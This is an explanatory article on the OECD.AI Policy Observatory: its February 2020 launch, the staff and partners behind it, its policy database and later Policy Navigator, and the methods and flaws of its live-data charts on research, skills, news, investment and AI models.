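# The OECD.AI Policy Observatory: its launch in February 2020, its policy database and its use since

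## How the Observatory was founded and who built it

The OECD AI Policy Observatory, or OECD.AI, is a public website where the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) records what governments are doing about artificial intelligence and shows data on how the technology is developing. The OECD launched it in Paris on 27 February 2020 to help countries act on the OECD AI Principles, a standard for trustworthy AI that OECD governments had adopted nine months earlier. The site has a database of national policies, a page for each country, charts based on outside data, and the OECD's own analysis.

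The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It has 38 member countries, according to the notes to the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, and most of them are rich. Its staff, the Secretariat, gather statistics, compare national policies and draft standards, which the member governments negotiate and adopt. The AI Principles are a Recommendation, a type of OECD agreement with no legal force. "We don't have an OECD police in charge of enforcing their implementation," Luis Aranda, an AI policy analyst at the OECD, told the news site PYMNTS.

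In *OECD's work on AI*, a talk she gave as the Observatory's administrator, Karine Perset (2020) described the Principles as non-binding but a strong political commitment, with the OECD monitoring what countries do. Monitoring is almost the only way the OECD can influence a government that ignores the Principles. The OECD imposes no penalty, but it can show that government what its peers have done, which requires collecting the policies in one place.

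### From a forum to a standard

The OECD's timeline of its AI work starts with an AI Foresight Forum in 2016, followed by a 2017 conference called *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*. According to PYMNTS, Angel Gurría, then the OECD's secretary-general, was already saying that AI offered extraordinary benefits but also raised red flags.

In September 2018, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences, the OECD set up an expert group with members from governments, business, universities, civil society and labour. OECD staff called it AIGO. By February 2019 the group had developed the proposal that led to the Principles. It also worked on a definition of an "AI system" and a description of such a system's life cycle. The definition matters for the later website because counting AI policies or AI researchers requires some agreement on what AI is.

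OECD governments adopted the Principles in May 2019. The text sets out five values-based principles for the people who build and run AI systems, who should, among other things, respect human rights, be open about their use of AI and answer for how their systems work. It also makes five recommendations to governments on public policy and international co-operation. By November 2020, Perset counted 37 OECD countries and 7 partner countries as supporters.

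In June 2019 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and other countries outside the OECD, endorsed its own AI principles, drawn from the OECD's. Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, chaired the G20's digital economy task force that year and led the discussion. In November 2019 he became chair of the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, the committee of national officials responsible for much of the organisation's AI work. His ministry also lent the OECD one of the analysts on its AI team and sent a vice-minister to speak at the Observatory's launch.

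### The launch in Paris

In July 2019 the same committee had decided to create a larger group of advisers, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI). The OECD opened the website at the network's first meeting, on 26 and 27 February 2020. The OECD (2020) described a network with members from 30 countries and the European Commission, plus business, trade unions, civil society, internet engineers and other international organisations such as UNESCO and the World Bank. GoodAI, a Prague research company whose policy director took part, counted 67 representatives. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI were among the companies represented.

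Adam Murray of the US State Department chaired the network. On the first day, OECD staff members Perset, Aranda, Nobuhisa Nishigata and Laura Galindo gave the experts a preview of the site. Over lunch, a group of legislators told them what parliaments expected from it. The experts then split up to compare existing ways of making AI trustworthy, from company codes of conduct to technical standards and regulation. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, presented the company's approach to its language model GPT-2.

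The second day began with classification. Researchers from MIT gave examples of how hard AI is to define, and Fernando Galindo-Rueda, a senior economist at the OECD, explained how the organisation had defined and classified other technologies so it could measure them. The organisers hoped for broad agreement by late 2020 on a consistent way to quantify AI. The OECD published its framework for classifying AI systems, developed by the network, in February 2022.

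At the launch, Andrew Wyckoff, director of the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, introduced the site, and Gabriela Ramos, the OECD's chief of staff, formally opened it. Perset and Audrey Plonk, head of the Digital Economy Policy Division, explained how it worked.

Plonk explained why the OECD built the Observatory in an interview that the technology news site VentureBeat published the following week. With the Principles agreed, she said, the OECD "could just put them on the shelf and walk away", but it wanted to get governments talking about how to carry them out and to give data to people who could use it. The user she had in mind was a small country that is starting to write a national AI strategy, has little expertise of its own, and wants to see what similar countries have done.

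The site she described has four pillars. The first is the Principles themselves, with examples of how countries and others have implemented them. The second covers policy areas. AI affects jobs, skills, trade and other subjects that separate OECD divisions handle, and this pillar brings their work together by subject. The third, trends and data, combines the OECD's own statistics with figures from outside partners, which at first included LinkedIn and Microsoft. The fourth covers countries and their initiatives. The OECD surveyed members and non-members about their policies, and visitors can click on a country to see, for example, its research spending or its economic strategy for AI. The OECD's launch leaflet, *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, described the database behind this pillar as a joint development with the European Commission. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy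 observatory and announces co-operation with EU* reported the partnership alongside the launch.

Plonk called all this "Phase 1". The OECD invited outsiders to the launch partly to hear what a second phase should contain, and their hopes for it varied a good deal.

Makiko Yamada, the Japanese vice-minister, said that officials who argue for a policy inside government need to "cite comparative materials from other countries", and that the site would let them find those materials online. Michael Schoenstein, who headed strategic foresight for the German government, argued that without a shared understanding of AI, governments do not know what they are measuring and so cannot judge whether their policies work. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, spoke more generally about building public trust in AI while protecting civil liberties and privacy.

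Carolyn Nguyen, Microsoft's director of technology policy, said the Observatory could help governments and others move from principles to practice. Microsoft was supplying data to the site, so she had an interest in it. Sasha Rubel of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, proposed that the OECD advise on economic and technical practice while UNESCO went deeper into its own fields and brought in gender equality and the concerns of poorer countries. That last point raised a difficulty, because the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, was offering to keep the world's record of AI policy. Ulrik Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, addressed this concern in his own remarks, saying, "This is not OECD-centred".

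The OECD picked these remarks for publication, and people who come to a launch tend to be polite. Yamada's and Schoenstein's are still worth remembering because each can be used to test the site. The first test is whether officials find usable comparisons there, and the second is whether the numbers measure the same thing from one country to the next.

### Who did what

The best evidence on the first version is the booklet of biographies the OECD prepared for the February 2020 meeting. Its last page lists the four-person AI team that served the Committee on Digital Economy Policy.

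Perset, a Franco-American, was the Observatory's administrator, and her entry lists developing the site as part of her job. She had earlier advised the governmental committee of ICANN, which co-ordinates internet domain names, and before that was counsellor to the OECD's science and technology directors. Nishigata had joined in July 2017 as an economist and policy analyst, on secondment from the Japanese ministry. Aranda also arrived in 2017, from Microsoft, where he had worked on strategy and managed business programmes. He has a degree in engineering, a master's in applied mathematics and a doctorate in economics.

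Galindo, whose full surname is Galindo-Romero, is a lawyer who had advised the Colombian presidency and joined in 2019. She collected and analysed AI policies from 60 countries for the pages on national strategies, and hers is the only one of the four entries that links a person to a single pillar.

Aranda's role is less clear. He helped present the preview on the first day and introduced the session on classification with Perset. According to PYMNTS, he was also part of the team that produced the Principles. He clearly belonged to the small group that built the first version of the website, but the evidence does not show which parts he worked on or whether he designed the database or the data pages.

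Plonk was one level above the team. A conference biography, *Ms Audrey Plonk*, lists her as head of the Digital Economy Policy Division from 2019 to 2023. She had worked on digital security at the OECD in 2007, then on security and public policy at the chipmaker Intel for more than ten years. The Principles predate her involvement in the Observatory's launch as a division head, so her role was to turn them into a public service and explain it. She later became one of the directorate's two deputy directors, with AI in her portfolio.

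The Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Ljubljana, did much of the technical work. In *Slovenia welcomes the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory*, Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) credited the institute's scientists with helping to prepare the site's visualisations and the analytical software behind them, which made it possible to follow AI through live data. The ministry expected them to work next on data about companies, the labour force and skills. Marko Grobelnik, who co-leads the institute's AI laboratory, presented the system at the launch. The ministry had an obvious interest in praising Slovenian scientists, but the OECD also credits them. Its speaker biography, *Marko Grobelnik*, describes his laboratory as the Observatory's "core technical partner".

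Lucia Russo probably joined after the February 2020 launch, since her name is missing from that month's team list and nothing links her to the launch. She is an economist who came from the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, where she designed policies on digital skills and led evaluations of EU research programmes. Her OECD staff profile, *Lucia Russo*, gives no joining date but describes her work as country reviews and the analysis of national AI strategies, policies and regulation. It places her in the AI unit of the Digital Economy Policy Division, so she was there before the OECD gave AI its own division, which it had done by April 2025. A newer biography, the World Policy Conference's *Lucia Russo*, adds that she co-ordinates the country reviews and leads work on a composite framework for measuring AI.

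The original team meanwhile changed. *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) reviewed national policies with input from Aranda. According to RegHorizon, an organiser of AI policy events, Galindo spent three years at the OECD in all and then went to Meta, where she ran a programme that brings policymakers and technology companies together. Perset stayed and headed the AI unit. By April 2025 she was acting head of the new division, according to her contributor page for SCAI, a Singapore conference (*Karine PERSET*, 2025).

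### Who paid

The Observatory's funding is harder to trace than the people who built it. The OECD's *Partners* page has a heading for the Observatory's supporters but gives no sums. Germany is the government with the clearest link. It led and supported AI-WIPS, a programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills that started in 2020. In its account of the launch, the OECD placed AI-WIPS under the Observatory and included in the programme the effort to define AI for measurement purposes. German support therefore went into research around the site, but the OECD's description of the programme does not establish whether Germany also paid for the website.

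Other contributions came in kind. Japan lent Nishigata, the Slovenian laboratory provided software and live metrics, and companies supplied data. The launch leaflet describes the Observatory as a project of the whole OECD, based in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, whose committees on digital economy policy and on science and technology policy were to convene people and carry out the work.

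### Who runs it now

In June 2020, four months after the Observatory opened, fourteen countries and the European Union founded a second international AI body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The OECD hosted its secretariat, while centres in Montréal and Paris supported its expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercialisation. For four years, the OECD ran its own AI programme and hosted this separate partnership, which included many of the same governments.

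The two combined in July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, and kept the GPAI name. The new partnership had 44 member countries, made up of all the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also took part. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46, and GPAI welcomed them at a ministerial meeting in New Delhi that month (GPAI, 2026).

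Under the rules in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, member countries take part as equals. A ministerial council sets the direction, and a plenary of all members meets twice a year to approve the work programme. A country that wants to join must adhere to the AI Principles, show that it is active on responsible AI and be able to nominate experts. It also pays EUR 20 000 a year, and existing members must approve its entry by consensus. Countries do not need to join to appear on the Observatory, whose policy database covers almost 70 of them.

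The OECD Secretariat supports GPAI and runs the website through its Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026. According to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*, she oversees the Observatory, GPAI and the expert network, and came from Denmark's mission to the United Nations, where she was chief adviser on technology, peace and security. Perset is now her deputy, according to the OECD's *Karine Perset*. At least two of the four staff members who previewed the site in February 2020, Perset and Aranda, were still writing for it in 2026. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page includes a March article on AI agents by Aranda, Rendtorff-Smith and others, and a July article co-written by Perset on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

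## The policy database and country dashboards

Government officials submit most entries in the Observatory's policy database by filling in a form. Each government can name one or more of these officials as national contact points to report its AI policies to the OECD. Originally, the OECD invited contact points to report, and its analysts reviewed each entry they submitted before it appeared on the country's page. In 2026 an entry goes online as soon as a contact point submits it, and the review comes afterwards.

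An entry describes one policy initiative, which may be a strategy, law, funding programme, advisory body or guideline. Each initiative counts once whatever its size, so a national strategy counts the same as a ministry's chatbot.

### A joint database with the European Commission

When the OECD built the Observatory, the European Commission already had its own project, AI Watch, which it had launched in December 2018 to monitor how Europe was developing and using AI. EU member states had also committed to writing national AI strategies, which gave the Commission a reason to track them.

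On 27 February 2020, the day the Observatory launched, the European Commission (2020) announced that it had agreed with the OECD to pool their analysis and to keep the information on AI Watch and OECD.AI consistent and up to date. The first phase of this work had produced the database, which started with more than 300 policies and strategies from nearly 60 countries. Next, the two organisations planned to publish AI Watch reports on the Observatory, share more data and design better ways of collecting it. They presented new features of the database at a webinar in June 2021, where Galindo-Romero and colleagues also launched their review of national policies.

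The OECD and the Commission were already running a similar database, STIP Compass, which covers science, technology and innovation policy in general. Its main data come from a survey of policymakers every two years (Valenzuela, Keenan and Howoldt, *STIP Compass*). *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data* (Tomoe, Howoldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent round, in which officials answered 54 questions between February and July 2025 and added about 2,100 policies, bringing the total to 8,700 from 64 countries and territories. The officials describe their own policies, with detailed guidance from the OECD and the Commission, which then curate the answers to make them more consistent.

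The AI database follows the same design on a smaller scale. It has the same two sponsors and the same basic unit (the policy initiative), and it also relies on officials to describe their own government's work. According to his OECD profile, Andrés Barreneche was responsible for developing the STIP Compass portal and worked in the directorate that houses the Observatory.

It is less clear how much the OECD carried over directly. In *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a table from Susan Aaronson's audit of the database in August 2022, some entries' web addresses contain numbers above 27,000, although the database held only about 800 entries at the time. These numbers would fit a numbering system shared with a larger collection, but they do not prove that the OECD copied any entries.

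### What the survey asks

The OECD has used the survey to track national AI policies since 2020. In a report to its governing Council, the OECD (2024) said that it invited contact points in 70 jurisdictions twice a year to report on regional as well as national policies. The survey stayed open, so the officials could also make changes between invitations.

The instructions they worked from in February 2023, *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, contain three main questions:

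- Which bodies co-ordinate and monitor AI policy across government?
- Which policies carry out the five recommendations to governments in the OECD AI Principles?
- Which policies deal with ethical problems such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability?

For each policy listed under these questions, the contact point should also report its budget, the policy areas it covers, the AI Principles it addresses, whether it has private funding and whether anyone has evaluated it.

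The contact point then chooses at least one of 25 policy instruments, or labels for the kind of action a government is taking. The OECD sorts them into four groups: governance, financial support, "AI enablers and other incentives", and guidance and regulation. A new strategy would be labelled "National strategies, agendas and plans", and a law on automated decisions "Emerging AI-related regulation". If no label fits, the contact point picks the closest one.

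The database's inclusion rules are fairly loose. An initiative has to be an AI policy or relate directly to AI, but a data protection law qualifies if it mentions automated decision-making, and a quantum computing programme qualifies if it mentions AI. Most entries should describe government-led work, but contact points can add public-private partnerships, joint investments and purchases of AI systems if they explain the government's role.

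These officials can edit their country's earlier answers, and they can leave a mandatory question blank if they tell the OECD about the problem. Aaronson (2022) points out in *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* that national policymakers, not the OECD Secretariat, decided what to list, and that they did not list everything. A gap on a country's page may therefore mean that the country has no such policy or that nobody reported it.

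In this first version of the database, visitors could browse by country, by policy instrument or by target group, meaning the people or organisations a policy is for. Someone comparing laws on automated decisions could pick the regulation label and see entries from every country that had used it. Search results depended on the labels, and the OECD warned contact points that an entry without one was less likely to turn up. Aaronson found the OECD's categories so unclear that she made her own.

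Selecting a country opened its dashboard, a page that shows the country's policies alongside charts of its AI research, jobs and investment.

### The rebuild of July 2025

In July 2025 the OECD replaced the database with a new one, the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN). Price (2025) reproduced the announcement in *Research Tools* on 10 July. The OECD later renamed GAIIN the Policy Navigator.

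*Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, by Eunseo Dana Choi and Luis Aranda, describes the changes to the policy database. The OECD consulted contact points and other users on the design. It improved the filters and layout, published updates faster and added the time of the last update to each entry. Coverage grew to more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations.

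Choi and Aranda also announced that the OECD would add initiatives from the EU's co-ordinated plan on AI and give contact points a simpler form for new entries. Entries submitted through the form would appear in real time, so they would be published before being checked rather than after.

### Inside an entry

The Navigator has an entry about itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), which is a good one to read closely because the facts are easy to check. It opens with two stamps. A national contact point added the entry on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December. The stamps give the role of the person who made the change, without a name. A short description follows, and then the fields:

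| Field | In this entry | Purpose of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Work of an international body | Separates such work from the policies of single countries |
| Initiative type | "Other" | Narrows the category down |
| Status | Active | Separates running initiatives from planned ones |
| Start year | 2019 | Places the initiative in time |
| Binding | No | Tells a reader whether anyone has to comply |

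The template also has a field for the related OECD AI Principles, as the Observatory's own entry, *OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI)*, shows.

The Navigator's entry is incomplete, and its start year is debatable. The space for a longer overview still read "To be determined" after the analyst updated the entry in December, more than five months after it went up. The entry gives the start year as 2019, when the OECD began collecting AI policies, but the OECD launched the Navigator in 2025. A researcher who sorted entries by start year would place this one six years before the product existed.

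The entry for the *OECD AI Index* (2025), a planned measure of trustworthy AI, has a similar problem. Its start year is 2023, but in July 2025 its status was "Proposed or under development". The start year can evidently mean the year work began, so it is not a reliable guide to when a policy took effect.

### Using the Navigator

Visitors to the front page, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), select a country or territory to see a list of its initiatives. The list gives each initiative's title, start year and a short summary, and users can filter it further before opening an entry. On the front page, the OECD also invites visitors to get in touch about policies it has missed.

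Canada's list, *AI initiatives from Canada*, ranges from national strategies to software for a single agency. It includes the country's first AI strategy, which dates from 2017 and gave CIFAR, a research institute, 125 million Canadian dollars to attract and train researchers. It also includes the strategy Canada launched in June 2026, a translation program that Statistics Canada is developing for its own staff, and a tool that converts the agency's statistical code from one programming language to another.

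Entries can have attachments. The entry for the *OECD AI Principles* has separate fields for an official PDF, other files and relevant web links, so users can download the text of a policy instead of relying on the summary.

OECD staff have filled some gaps in the Canadian entries themselves. Canada announced *AI for Growth* (2026), a three-year programme worth 174 million Canadian dollars to help smaller companies adopt AI, in its 2025 budget. An OECD analyst added it to the database on 17 July 2026, as the entry's stamp shows, and an analyst updated it eleven days later.

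### Why the total is not a count of new policies

The database has grown at every stage, though unevenly. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) reported that it held over 620 policies in early 2021, about twice the number at launch. In March 2025 the database's page, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), reported over 1,000. The latest count is in *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents a tool that helps governments find gaps in their AI policies.

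| Date | Entries | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | over 300 | nearly 60 countries | European Commission |
| Early 2021 | over 620 | over 60 countries and the EU | Galindo and colleagues |
| August 2022 | 814 | 61 countries and the EU | Aaronson |
| January 2024 | 1,020 | 70 jurisdictions | OECD |
| March 2025 | over 1,000 | 69 countries and the EU | *National AI policies & strategies* |
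| July 2025 | over 1,300 | over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations | *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* |
| June 2026 | 2,297 | over 80 jurisdictions | *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* |

The database gained about 12 entries a month between August 2022 and January 2024, and about 90 a month between July 2025 and June 2026. The way the OECD collects entries explains much of the difference. Governments were busy with AI in the second period, but they are unlikely to have been making policy seven times as fast.

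Part of the growth comes from new participants. Armenia, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Uganda, Ukraine and Uzbekistan all joined soon after Aaronson's count. By December 2024 the list of participants in *National AI policies & strategies* also included Indonesia and the African Union. A country that joins can report everything it has done so far, which then counts as growth. Existing participants also add old programmes. Belgium listed a nanoelectronics research centre that began work in 1984, and Italy listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969.

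The database's scope has widened too. International organisations, cities and provinces now have entries. One list of 20 entries in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* from 2026 includes an ordinance from the Argentine municipality of Escobar, software that marks Turkish exam papers, and a British tool that writes up meetings. Another 20 entries in the *Navigator* include an Estonian program for drafting procurement documents and a chatbot that answers the public's questions about Canadian taxes. By a rough count, more than half of these 40 entries describe AI that a public body uses or offers to the public, and nine come from below the national level. The sample is small and may not be typical of the whole database.

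These tools are useful to know about, especially for an official considering buying one, but they differ in kind from a law or a strategy. STIP Compass defines a policy initiative partly by whether the government expects it to change or guide how people and organisations in the national innovation system behave, and an internal translation program would probably not meet that criterion.

To prepare for the first release of the policy toolkit, OECD staff also looked for topics on which the Navigator had too few examples. They then collected and uploaded missing initiatives so that each topic would have some from several regions. Some of the increase up to June 2026 therefore reflects what the OECD needed for the toolkit, though the documentation does not give the number of initiatives added.

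Schoenstein, the German official who spoke at the launch, wanted figures that mean the same thing in every country, but the totals do not. Tomoe and colleagues warn users of STIP Compass that initiatives differ in scope and scale, which limits what anyone can conclude from adding them up. The warning applies at least as well to the AI database.

### Speed against checking

Under the 2026 rules in *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, a submission appears on the site immediately. OECD analysts then review and validate the entries, as do national contact points twice a year. The OECD does not vet submissions for effectiveness, so a policy's presence in the Navigator is not evidence that it worked or that the OECD recommends it.

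Publishing entries quickly, rather than holding them for approval, makes sense for the user Plonk had in mind in 2020, an official in a small country writing a first AI strategy. That official needs to know what other governments are doing now, and even a thin entry gives the name of a policy and a country to contact.

The risk is greater for anyone who relies on the details. If analysts miss a mistake, it could stay online for about six months until the next round of validation, and the official who checks it then may be the one who made it. Contact points know their country's policies well, but they have a reason to present them favourably. Aaronson examined 814 entries and found 30 blanks and four duplicates that earlier checks had missed.

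Readers can check some summaries against the original documents. In June 2026 the Navigator had 1,091 documents for its 2,297 entries, so more than half the entries had none, although some of those may link to a government web page instead.

STIP Compass puts more weight on checking. The OECD and the Commission curate its answers and publish a scorecard for every country, which shows how much information is missing compared with the median country. In 2025, 81% of initiatives had an estimate of yearly spending, up from 74% two years earlier. But a survey every two years would be too slow for AI, because a law passed just after the 2025 round closed might not appear until 2027.

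The OECD could adopt the scorecards without the timetable. The scorecards would not delay any entries, and they would show users which countries' pages were thin or out of date. Vetting policies for effectiveness would be much harder, because it would require evidence that many governments have not collected, and the OECD would have to judge the members that direct its work.

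## The live data and how they are computed

The policy database depends on what governments report about themselves, but the charts that the OECD calls live data come mostly from companies and other outside partners. The OECD explains that it uses these sources because governments do not have access to much of the information about AI.

The OECD (2020) described the first of these charts in a methodological note from February 2020, which it updated in June. Marko Grobelnik's AI Lab at the Jožef Stefan Institute built the charts using data from three partners. Microsoft Academic Graph was a database of research publications, LinkedIn is a networking site where people list their jobs and skills, and Event Registry collects online news.

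### Research papers

Microsoft's software tagged each paper with fields of study. The OECD counted a paper as AI research if one of its tags came under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in Microsoft's classification. Papers on speech recognition or computer vision counted only if those fields also came under one of the two headings, so the OECD expected its totals to be somewhat low.

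The OECD counts each paper as one unit and divides it equally among the authors. If four authors work at institutions in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets 4/6 of the paper and China and France get 1/6 each. In the collaboration charts, the same paper counts as one full collaboration between each pair of countries, regardless of how many authors each country has.

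Under the 2020 rules, a multinational company's papers were counted under the country of its headquarters. A paper written in an American company's Zurich laboratory therefore counted as American, which matters to a Swiss official who wants to know how much AI research happens in Switzerland.

The OECD judged the quality of papers using a Microsoft ranking called saliency. A paper ranked highly if it influenced other highly ranked papers or came from well-ranked authors, institutions or journals, and its rank fell if researchers stopped paying attention to it. Microsoft's software estimated how fast ranks should fall, so users of the site could not easily reproduce the rankings.

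The developers also trained a program to sort papers by AI Principle. To pick training examples, they gave a paper one point for each highly relevant keyword and 0.3 for each less relevant one. They then added a measure of how closely the paper's wording resembled the keyword list and the OECD's guidance on that principle, and trained the program on the 10,000 highest-scoring papers.

### Skills and migration

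LinkedIn members enter their own skills. In 2020 the company recognised more than 35,000 skills and sorted them into 249 groups, including one for AI. It then listed the 50 most characteristic skills for each occupation, favouring those that are common in the occupation and rare elsewhere. Skills that people list in every occupation, such as Microsoft Word, therefore rank lower.

AI skills penetration is the share of the 50 skills listed for an occupation that belong to the AI group. If four of the 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, penetration is 8%. The figure is a share of listed skills, not of people, so it does not mean that 8% of engineers have AI skills.

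To compare countries, LinkedIn divides a country's AI skill penetration by the global average for the same occupations. If AI skills make up 12% of the characteristic skills in a country's occupations and 8% in the same occupations worldwide, the country's relative penetration is 1.5. The OECD's *LinkedIn data*, which describes the current method, uses Peru as an example. If only two Peruvian occupations had AI skills, the global average would cover only those two. This prevents differences in the mix of jobs from distorting the comparison, but it also lets a country with a few AI specialists score as high as one that uses AI throughout its economy.

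Migration figures come from members who change the location on their profile, for example from Paris to London. The formula is:

net migration = (arrivals − departures) ÷ LinkedIn members in the country × 10,000

If a country has 2 million LinkedIn members, and 900 people with AI skills arrive in a year while 500 leave, the net gain is 400 people, or 2 per 10,000 members. The OECD compared LinkedIn's data for 2015 with its own migration statistics and found that LinkedIn covered about 21.4% of the moves. Coverage was best for skilled workers moving between rich countries.

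The definition has changed since then. From 2019 the figures also include people with AI job titles, and the OECD advises caution in comparing them with earlier years. From 2023 LinkedIn separates "AI engineering" skills, such as deep learning, from "AI literacy" skills, such as prompt engineering or using ChatGPT. Only engineering skills count towards the migration figures.

### News

The OECD measures the sentiment of news articles with VADER, a free program that has a list of words, each with a positive or negative score. Its rules for combining words let "very" strengthen a word and "not" reverse it. VADER scores the first five sentences of an article between -1 and 1. The OECD labels scores below -0.1 negative, those above 0.1 positive, and the rest neutral. The OECD's *Event Registry data* still gives the same method and cut-offs.

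VADER's developers designed it for social media, and it scores the words in an article rather than the writer's opinion of AI. A report on software that helps doctors find tumours might open with several sentences about illness and death, and get a negative score even though the news is good.

### Job adverts and investment

In February 2021, Grobelnik and staff from LinkedIn, GitHub and Elsevier took part in the launch of new charts on jobs and skills at the OECD's *Data highlight* session. In a second methodological note, from about 2021, the OECD listed nine partners. The new ones were the online course provider Coursera, Google Trends, the software-sharing site GitHub, Elsevier's Scopus database of publications, the job site Adzuna and Preqin, a company that tracks private investment.

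The Adzuna charts show the Slovenian laboratory's work most clearly. Every week the system processed about 125,000 job adverts from 16 countries, in several languages. The laboratory's software matched each advert to up to ten Wikipedia articles, each representing a skill. Because Wikipedia links articles on the same subject across languages, a German advert and an English one could count towards the same skill. Other programs grouped about 800 skills into 16 categories, including AI, and experts named the categories.

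Preqin's data needed more guesswork. For 2012 to 2020, 18% of venture capital deals for US start-ups and 63% of those for Chinese start-ups had no recorded amount. Where it could, the OECD used the median for similar deals in the same country, year and stage of funding. This raised the world total by 7%, the US total by 5% and the Chinese total by 11%. Preqin also did not record how much each investor put into a deal, so the OECD divided the money equally among them. If two American funds and one Japanese fund invested USD 90 million together, USD 60 million counted as American.

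### From Microsoft's graph to OpenAlex

The OECD later replaced Microsoft Academic Graph with its successor, OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million research publications. According to the OECD's *OpenAlex*, the rules for identifying AI papers and dividing them between countries stayed the same, but the quality measure changed. Instead of saliency, the OECD now uses a formula that anyone can work out:

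quality score = citations ÷ (upcoming year − year of publication)

A score of up to 0.828 is "low", a score above 0.946 is "high", and anything in between is "medium". For a 2023 paper scored in 2026, the upcoming year is 2027, so the OECD divides its citations by four. Three citations give 0.75, which is low, and four give 1.0, which is high, so no 2023 paper scored that year can be medium.

The same problem affects all recent papers:

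| Year of publication | Citations divided by | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | impossible | 1 or more |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 to 3 | impossible | 4 or more |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 to 4 | impossible | 5 or more |
| 2021 | 6 | 0 to 4 | 5 | 6 or more |

In 2026 a paper must be at least five years old to count as medium quality, and a new paper becomes high quality with its first citation, even if its own author cites it. The OECD says it based the cut-offs on the distribution of average yearly citations in AI. Averages vary much less than individual papers do, which may be why the two cut-offs are so close together. The OECD admits that citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but a more basic fault is that the formula puts most of the research a policymaker would want to see into only two of its three categories. Setting the cut-offs further apart, based on the scores of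 individual papers, would fix this.

### The partners in late 2026

By late 2026 the OECD listed these sources for the live data:

| Subject | Source |
|---|---|
| News | Event Registry |
| Research | OpenAlex, Elsevier (Scopus) |
| Jobs and skills | LinkedIn |
| Investment | Preqin |
| Software development | GitHub |
| Education | Studyportals |
| Search trends | Google Trends |
| Demographics of programmers | Stack Overflow's user survey |
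| Knowledge flows between countries | Stack Overflow |
| Use of AI models | OpenRouter |
| Models and datasets | Hugging Face, AIKoD, Artificial Analysis |
| Computing power | Oxford Innovation |

Coursera and Adzuna are no longer on the list. Most of the additions measure AI models, which the 2020 charts did not cover.

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models and publishes figures on how many tokens, or pieces of text, the models process. These figures show which models its customers use, but its customers are only part of the market. *State of AI*, a report based on OpenRouter's data, found that small models were losing share. The Mozilla.ai article *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* questioned this finding. People can run many small models on their own computers, and OpenRouter has no record of that use.

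Hugging Face is a site where developers share models and datasets. The OECD's *Hugging Face* covers the number of models, their tasks and sizes, and dataset downloads. A developer can download a model, adjust it and upload it again under a new name, so the count includes some models more than once.

The OECD also uses Hugging Face data to simulate training costs. It assumes that developers train every model from scratch on 20 tokens of text per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), using Nvidia A100 chips at USD 1.10 an hour and 55% efficiency. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, to get the number of calculations. On these assumptions, a model with 1 billion parameters costs about USD 214 to train. One with 10 billion costs about USD 21,400, a hundred times as much, because it has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the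 text. The OECD warns that the results are probably too high, since many developers only adjust existing models. Only about 13% of the models with an upload date had a known number of parameters.

AIKoD (AI knowledge on Demand) is the OECD's database of what cloud companies charge for AI models. *AIKoD data* covers 51 cloud providers and models from developers in 14 countries, though restricted access leaves gaps, including in China. A text model's price is 75% of its input price plus 25% of its output price. A model that costs USD 2 per million input tokens and USD 8 per million output tokens therefore has a price of USD 3.50 per million tokens.

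Providers of reasoning models also charge for tokens the user never sees, so the OECD multiplies the output price of these models by a coefficient. It defines the coefficient as final output divided by total output, which would be less than one and so lower the price. For a model that produces three hidden tokens for every visible one, the coefficient would be 0.25 and the price in the example would fall to USD 2. Dividing total output by final output instead gives a coefficient of 4 and a price of USD 9.50, which is closer to what the user pays. The mistake may be only in the written definition, but anyone comparing prices of reasoning models should check whether it is also in the calculation.

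AIKoD takes some of its quality scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's main index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

The computing data, which the OECD developed with Oxford University Innovation, show where cloud companies offer chips for AI. The OECD's *AI compute* grades each cloud zone, a location with one or more data centres, by the best chip available there. A zone with a handful of top chips gets the same grade as one with thousands, because the providers do not publish how many chips each zone has. The OECD plans to use the research behind these data, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, in its AI Index.

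### Missing and outdated data

The research charts rely on incomplete data about authors' institutions. In 2020 the OECD knew the institutions for about 51% of AI papers in Microsoft's graph, and it gives the same figure for OpenAlex. Coverage could be similar because OpenAlex succeeded the graph, but the text around the figure is also nearly identical, so the OECD may have reused the old figure without measuring again. The OECD warns that the charts may understate collaboration.

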